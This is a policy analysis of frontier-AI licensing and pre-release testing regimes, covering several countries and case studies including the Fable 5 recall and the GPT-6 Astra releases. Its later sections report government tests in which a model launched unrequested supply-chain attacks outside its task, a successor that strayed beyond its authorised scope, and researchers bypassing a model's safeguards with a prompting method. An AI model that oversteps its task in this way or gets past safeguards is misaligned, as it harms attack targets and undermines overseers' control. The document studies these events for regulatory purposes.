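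China's experience is good evidence against the claim that any check before release would kill an AI industry, since Chinese developers have released many competitive models under these rules. It is weaker evidence that a licence for dangerous capabilities would burden developers as little, because a thousand questions about politics and privacy cost much less to run than attacks on simulated networks. It also gives some support to the fear of political abuse, because the Chinese state created its checks largely to control speech, and a company that wants to launch has little choice but to accept the criteria.

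### The American executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the US government a procedure for testing models but no power to make developers submit them. Under Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models exceed the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

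In the order's text, the 30 days come before partners such as operators of critical infrastructure get early access, though news reports often describe them as a period before release. Public release may come weeks later, which gives the government more time if it keeps its access. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed three days would still comply.

The trigger is so narrow that it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing viruses but poor at hacking. Mills says the American review also covers biological and chemical weapons, but section 3 mentions only cyber capabilities. CAISI's separate testing agreements allow wider tests, again with the developers' consent.

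Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend its most powerful models. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if the government kept a model for longer than 30 days.

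*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also warns that the government would be collecting sensitive details about models in one place, where hackers might look for them. The order provides no new money for the work.

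The United States briefly required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden imposed this rule by executive order in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. The rule required only notification, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. De Mooy notes that the act is one of the few ways a president could try to force companies to comply now. Otherwise the government can offer an incentive, such as letting companies advertise that a model has completed the review. Customers would have trouble judging such a claim because they couldn't see the tests.

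### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it at the start of August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details. White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and the other developers did not learn the details.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), policymakers had expected to see the framework, and a White House official replied that officials weren't going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and in October.

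The procedure can be public even if the hacking tests stay secret, because knowing which office to contact, when the 30 days begin or who will see its model weights doesn't help a start-up cheat on a test. Unless those rules are published, nobody outside the process can tell whether officials treat developers equally.

It also isn't clear which officials will run the tests in the long term. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, has a role in the framework. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

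### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord has four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to set up an internal team to make sure this monitoring works. An external auditor and an independent committee of the company's board then check the company.

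Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies for "self-policing". The accord includes no fines, and in early November the Associated Press found that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

The companies and the administration met again on 3 December and agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

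| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have agreed on auditing standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper report on the meeting, adds that the companies stressed the need for such standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body. Developers would then choose the auditor and have a large part in writing the standards.

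The accord is broader than the executive order because it covers training as well as release and includes biology and chemistry. But an auditor who finds a serious problem has no power to delay a model. That decision stays with the company, as it did when OpenAI paused its own training in August.

The accord could still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If an unaudited model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could tell a court that six of the developer's competitors had promised to hire auditors. A developer that expects this has a reason to hire an auditor too. But the effect depends on somebody suing after the harm, so it can't replace a decision before release.

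The administration may go further in 2027. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate AI policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February.

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closer to a federal licence than any scheme the administration has adopted. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

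The bill bars developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the programme, but this rule doesn't stop them from releasing a model that gets a bad result. A developer could cooperate fully, learn that its model can hack into banks, and release it the next day without breaking the rule. The senators seem to have intended the programme as a first step, because the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. To turn the bill into a licensing law, Congress would need to add criteria for passing and a power to refuse release.

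The minimum fine is also a weak deterrent. Three months of violations would cost about $90 million, while the company in the earlier example would gain $1.5 billion. A court could impose more, but a company that expected only the minimum would have a strong reason to break the law and pay the fine.

Other legislators have focused on audits. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also put existing federal programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within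 hours, largely because it would freeze state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

An audit of the company every six months can't serve as a check on each release. A developer that brings out a new model every two months would release three between audits. The auditor could find that the company had tested the first one badly, but customers would already have been using it for months.

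Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version in which stricter state laws would remain in force, but she hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

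The argument over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, also affects licensing. A federal law that required only audits and reports, and stopped states from going further, could prevent any American government from requiring approval until Congress changed the law. If the federal law set only a minimum, California could add its own licence, as long as the licence was constitutional.

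Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes each side's position on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that different rules in 50 states would be hardest on small businesses. He has a point about definitions and paperwork, but few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations, so rules limited to models of that size would rarely apply to them.

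All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

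Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for a compulsory risk framework for developers of frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A law requiring audits and incident reports therefore looks more likely than one requiring a licence. A serious accident could change that quickly, as the drug deaths of 1937 did for the regulation of medicines.

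### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that could move testing from voluntary to compulsory. According to the passage that Marcus quotes, developers would also work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release.

Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can expel them. It can do this because the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A private body could license AI developers if Congress passed a similar law, but without one, a developer that disliked its test results could leave.

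The gradual start is sensible because it lets the body find flaws in its tests before anyone's business depends on them. But somebody has to declare the assessment "effective and robust" before it becomes compulsory, and developers who expect to fail can always delay that by naming another flaw. A statute could prevent this delay by making the tests compulsory on a set date unless Congress postpones it.

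Marcus particularly welcomes the role for independent technical experts because the US government has considered taking stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money if it refused that developer's model. Hassabis also has an interest, since Google DeepMind would be among the first companies the body assessed.

### California and the states that followed

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers in California to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

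The developer can publish the report on the day of release, so officials have no chance to object in advance. The law does include two measures that the scientists asked for in some form. It penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as Bengio and colleagues want developers to answer for false safety claims. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which most of the other regimes don't cover. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general has to go to court to get it.

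Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to avoid both the risk of locking in bad rules by regulating too early and the risk of leaving people exposed by waiting. Disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use later. They accept that SB 53 shouldn't be the final step, and that California needs more people who can evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they are well informed but not entirely independent.

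As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another Californian bill, would have let the attorney general designate independent private organisations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if sued for injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

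New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Regulators wouldn't have had to approve each model, but a court could have punished a reckless release. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislators later agreed on a version that is closer to California's law and omits that ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

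Ziosi and colleagues also count Illinois (SB 315) among the states that have taken up California's approach. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, which would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Such laws can spread without much lobbying from the scientists, because a developer that already publishes a framework in California can comply elsewhere at little extra cost. A state that required a licence would probably face much stronger resistance, and some companies might stop offering their models there.

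The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

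### Australia and Britain

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluations of their models and notify the government quickly of incidents. The bill hadn't passed by mid-November, according to Mills. To support their case, Australian officials have cited an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Giving evaluators a right to test models would solve the access problem that CAISI and the UK AISI have, but officials would need a further power to stop a release if the results were bad.

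The UK AISI is one of the best-funded government evaluators, but Britain has no law on frontier models for it to enforce. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It has been in government since July 2024 but has not put a frontier AI bill before Parliament. The UK AISI can find that a model is able to take over a company network and publish the result, but it can't require the developer to submit its next model for testing or delay that model's release.

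### The regimes compared

The answers in the table apply to general frontier models. "Submitted" means the developer must let an outside body examine the model before release.

| Regime | Must models be submitted? | Can release be held back? | Can a released model be withdrawn? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No; developers notify the Commission and test their own models | Not by requiring approval | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
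| China's Interim Measures | Yes, for public services, with a security assessment | Yes, in practice, mainly over content | Yes, by suspending the service | Orders, suspension, and penalties under other laws |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Only if the developer agrees | Not under this order | None |
| White House accord | No; companies hire auditors | Only by the company | Only by the company | None |
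| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, until the developer takes part; not for a bad result alone | The fine continues while a developer breaks the rules | At least $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act (draft) and FRONTIER Act (bill) | No; audits of developers | No approval requirement | Not a main feature of either | Not settled while the text is changing |
| Hassabis's standards body (proposal) | Voluntary at first, then yes | Yes, in the compulsory stage | Not specified; developers help fix critical weaknesses | Exclusion from the US market |
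| California SB 53 | No; developers publish reports | No | No specific power | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | No; certification is voluntary | No | No | Uncertified developers lack the legal defence |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No; both follow California's approach | No | No specific power | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
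| Australia's AI Standards legislation (proposed) | Developers must allow independent evaluation | Not among the main duties | Not among the main duties | Not settled until the bill passes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No power specific to frontier models | None |

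## What happens when a model fails

The scientists proposed measures against dangerous models, ranging from extra paperwork to terminating every copy. But they spread these over several documents and never combined them into a procedure.

### From closer checks to shutdown

The mildest measure is closer scrutiny. In Venice, the IDAIS signatories wanted developers to write a safety case for any model above an early-warning threshold. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case would also have to cover the company, including its incentives and lines of accountability. An authority might ask who can stop a launch, and whether that person's bonus depends on the launch date. To do this, it needs staff who can judge the answers and the right to demand documents.

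Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to limit who may use exceptionally capable future systems and what those systems may do without a person's agreement. Access controls could let only approved companies use a model that finds software flaws. Limits on autonomy could let a hospital's model suggest drug doses but require a doctor to confirm each one.

Access controls work only if the developer knows who its customers are. Limits on autonomy are harder to enforce. In a hospital, for example, the developer can't see whether a doctor reads the model's suggestion before clicking "confirm", so hospital inspectors would have to check. Both measures also need security that can keep out state-level hackers, which Bengio and colleagues demand in the same sentence, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the developer's approval.

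The approval clause in the Venice statement would let a state refuse further training. The authority would order the developer to stop, then monitor its data centres to check that it had. Monitoring is difficult because the same chips can train one model and run another. An order against all further training would also prevent developers from repairing the model, since they usually do that by training it more.

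Bengio and colleagues also want governments to be able to halt development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities". A halt to deployment takes a model away from people who already use it, so somebody has to plan for the hospitals and banks that rely on it. Without such a plan, officials would hesitate to order a halt.

The harshest measure comes from the Ditchley meeting, where the IDAIS signatories wanted crossing a red line to mandate "immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies, through rapid and safe shutdown procedures. They didn't say whether termination means switching the copies off or deleting them. Either way, the authority needs to know where the copies are, and some may be held by cloud companies or in the developer's backup system. If the model crossed the red line on self-copying, any list of copies is probably wrong.

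The same signatories asked governments to cooperate to "instantiate and preserve" the capacity for shutdown. Preserving it matters because shutting a model down gets more expensive each year as more businesses build it into their work. A government could maintain the capacity with drills in which, for example, a power company has to run for a day without its AI system.

Liability, by contrast, punishes a developer after something has gone wrong. Besides liability for false safety claims, Bengio and colleagues want developers and owners to be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This includes harm that foreseeably comes from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. But a victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer has to be able to pay. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay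 for at most a twentieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak on its own to prevent the worst disasters.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a country turns these measures into law without adding anything, and a developer submits a model called Larch. Under the law, a model crosses the early-warning threshold if it takes over a simulated company network in more than 5% of attempts. The law also copies the Beijing red line that no system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own.

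The scientists' wording leaves room for disagreement about what counts as failing. Suppose a model called Larch takes over a simulated network in 1 of 40 attempts. The developer points out that 2.5% is half the limit, so Larch needs only limited testing. An official replies that a model that has done something once is able to do it, so Larch has crossed a red line and the developer must terminate every copy. Both arguments are consistent with the wording. A legislature would have to set a numerical threshold for the red line too, and say how closely a simulated network must resemble a real one.

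One success in 40 runs is inconclusive. The 95% upper bound on Larch's true success rate is about 11%, so the model may be well over the limit. To bring the bound below 5%, the authority would need a result such as 6 successes in 240 runs. Because Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, Larch's release should wait until the extra runs are finished. The authority should set the number of extra runs in advance. Otherwise the developer could keep asking for more until the model passed by chance, or an official who disliked the company could keep ordering more until it failed.

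Larch succeeds in 20 of the 240 extra runs, or about 8%. Even the lower 95% bound is now above 5%, so the authority orders a halt.

The emergency powers that Bengio and colleagues propose, including the halt, would last "until adequate protections are ready", but they don't say who decides that the protections are adequate. The developer will soon say they are. The authority could avoid a long dispute by writing the condition for lifting the halt into the order, for example that Larch must stay under 5% on a new set of networks. It could also be required to renew the order every 30 days and give its reasons each time.

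The documents leave open whether internal use counts as deployment, so it is unclear whether the developer's three hundred engineers who use Larch to write code could keep doing so after it fails. The authority could ban general internal use but allow a named team to repair Larch on isolated computers.

If the developer deletes Larch's weights, nobody can study why the model failed, and an appeal becomes pointless because there is no model left to restore. If the developer keeps the weights, somebody may steal them. The authority could require the developer to keep one encrypted copy that neither the developer nor the authority can open alone, along with the copy that the repair team uses. It would also need a rule for earlier checkpoints and for smaller models that the developer trained on Larch's answers, since these may have some of the same abilities.

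Banning a model permanently after one failure would be harsh and would leave the developer no reason to repair it. But repeated attempts make a model more likely to pass by chance. If the authority passes any model after 59 attacks in a row fail, a model on which 5% of attacks succeed has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can submit the same model ten times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. The authority should therefore combine the results from every test of an unchanged model instead of starting afresh.

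A changed model needs a new test on networks the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise the developer could train Larch until it fails on the authority's network but can still take over others. The testers should also fine-tune a copy, in case the repair has only hidden the ability.

**Who may appeal?** The developer believes that 9 of the 20 successes came from a bug in the simulated network, which would leave 11 in 240, or just under 5%. It needs a way to appeal, and none of the documents provides one. Customers who lost access might also want to appeal, as might a bank that thinks the authority was wrong to approve a model that can attack it. If only developers can appeal, the authority will have to defend its refusals in court but never its approvals, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful models.

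Suppose the developer repairs Larch, the authority approves it, and a criminal gang then uses it to shut down a hospital. One successful attack doesn't disprove the developer's claim that Larch succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts, so the developer might escape the liability for false claims that Bengio and colleagues propose. The hospital would have to argue that the attack was foreseeable and preventable. To make liability for false claims useful, the authority would need developers to make claims about what happens in the world, such as how quickly they will detect and stop an attack. But developers facing such liability would try to claim as little as possible.

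### The order against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government halted two models without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to let foreign nationals anywhere use either model without a licence. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the order applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

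Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the problem. They used a prompting method to get past Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's, which is that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor.

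Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. This is fairly strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and stood to benefit from that result. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* likewise says the capabilities were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The comparison doesn't address Sacks's other complaint, that the company wouldn't act when the government asked.

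Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what counts as failing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, applying that standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt all new releases. At launch, the company had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding didn't disprove the second claim.

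Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

This is a sensible start, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. But Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and a regulator would need its own cut-off for ordering a recall.

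#### Who assessed the risk, and by what right

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, and that the law didn't require such a review for this type of letter. His testimony leaves unclear what, if anything, CAISI had concluded about the jailbreak before 12 June.

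Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says these grounds had never been used for a worldwide rule covering every foreign person.

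The main legal doubt is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer, since the user never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress has also been considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that someone could copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. It argues that this reply is weak because the same regulations don't treat potential access alone to a technology as a release of it.

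No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. Courts may therefore never review a short halt unless they have to rule within days.

#### How the models came back

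Six days into the shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria for lifting the order, a timeline, and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability. A good refusal should have included answers to nearly all of these questions.

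Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, the day the members had set as their deadline. He let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". For two weeks, the order had kept some of Anthropic's staff from using the model they were supposed to fix. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the weights might do this.

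The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why the models had to go offline.

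The repair is also a mild example of training to the test, because blocking one known technique 99% of the time doesn't show how well the safeguards will block the next one. Anthropic has opened a programme for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks, and their reports would give a regulator better evidence than rerunning the old test.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their research. It also wants Congress to make rules for all developers and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

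### GPT-5.6 and the permission that nobody gave

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. GPT-5.6 hadn't failed any published test, and OpenAI had rated it below its own Critical level for cybersecurity.

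The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July.

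Accounts differ on whether this was a licence. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited Executive Order 14409, which rules out compulsory licensing. But a week earlier Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to a source, he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6 too.

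Legally, the official was probably right, since nobody has identified a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing the model to everyone in June. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

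Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". It is in some ways worse for a developer than formal licensing, because the government never refused anything, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal. The public doesn't know what CAISI tested or what result would have prolonged the preview. The administration also can't take much credit for the tests if, as the official said, they did not affect permission.

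### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its next two decisions under its own rules. On 1 September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began to release Astra to selected organisations, with ordinary paying customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

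Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to mandate these access controls, but here the developer chose them and can loosen them. OpenAI has already said it plans to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Under a licence, the company would have needed the authority's agreement before each new stage.

OpenAI went further with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the model's October release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent leaves its scope if, for example, someone asks it to check one server and it also breaks into another. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a bad test result. But the decision has every gap that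 Larch ran into. The report doesn't say what failure rate OpenAI would accept, whether staff can still use the model, or what the model must do to be reconsidered for release.

| Model | Who found the problem | Who decided | On what authority | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's researchers | The Commerce Secretary | Export-control law, which lawyers dispute | Back after 19 days, with a new classifier |
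| GPT-5.6 | White House offices, after OpenAI showed the government what it could do | OpenAI, at the government's request | None that anyone has named | General release after a 13-day preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | Its Preparedness Framework | Release with restricted cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | Its control over its own product | No October release |

### Did AISI's finding change anything?

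The UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims will later install.

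The difference is probably real. If each model had 48 runs, which would fit both percentages, Astra completed the attack 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 3 times. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If there were more runs, the evidence would be stronger.

AISI reported the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. AISI had the model before the launch, so OpenAI may have known about the result earlier and may have strengthened its safeguards in response. But nothing in the dates suggests that the finding delayed the release. News of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a similar fault, came out on the same day as AISI's report, but Reuters attributes that decision to OpenAI's internal tests.

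OpenAI could reasonably answer that it never released the version AISI tested to the public. Astra's ability to attack was already known after OpenAI classed it as Critical, so a safety case for it would have to rest on safeguards. The classifiers might stop attacks the model starts by itself as well as those a user requests. AISI's result greatly weakens a different argument, that Astra can be trusted to stay within its task when nothing stops it.

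The severity of the response in these cases had little to do with the strength of the evidence. In June, all users lost access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose results weaker models could match. In September, AISI, a government institute, tested a more capable model that launched unrequested attacks in more than a quarter of runs, and that model stayed on sale. The most obvious reason for the difference is that Lutnick had a legal power he was willing to stretch, and AISI had none. A more respectable reason is that Amazon got past the safeguards of a released product, while AISI tested a model without its usual safeguards.

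Under a licensing law, an authority with AISI's result could have required OpenAI to resubmit Astra with its classifiers on. If the attacks had almost disappeared, the authority could have approved the release on condition that the classifiers stayed on. If the attacks had continued at close to 29%, it would have had strong grounds to refuse.

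## Foreign models and open weights

A national licence binds only the companies and people that a country's courts can reach. A developer abroad can release a model that the country's own authority would have refused to license, and criminals anywhere can then use it against targets in that country.

In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories wanted regulators in each country to adopt requirements that match global standards. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to get access to global markets. The signatories didn't specify whether a country that failed would lose foreign sales of its AI models or of all its goods. In Venice, the signatories also called for an international body where national AI safety authorities would meet, mutual recognition of national rules, and research into ways of checking other states' claims.

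### When one country refuses a model

Suppose a developer in country B wants customers in country A and applies for a licence there. A's testers find that the model takes over a simulated company network in 12% of attempts. The limit is 5%, so the authority refuses the licence. B has no licensing law, so the developer releases the model there anyway, on its own servers.

Acting alone, A can forbid the developer to sell to A's residents and order payment companies in A to stop serving the developer. This reduces use of the model in A, but A needs B's help to prevent a gang in B from using it to attack a hospital in A.

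| Mechanism | What it could do about the model | What it needs from B |
|---|---|---|
| Market access tied to an audit (Beijing) | Cost B foreign sales until it adopts rules that would stop such a release | Willingness to admit auditors, and enough foreign sales to care about |
| International body (Venice) | Warn A that the model exists, pass A's test results to B, and coordinate the response to an attack | A safety authority that registers models and shares what it knows |
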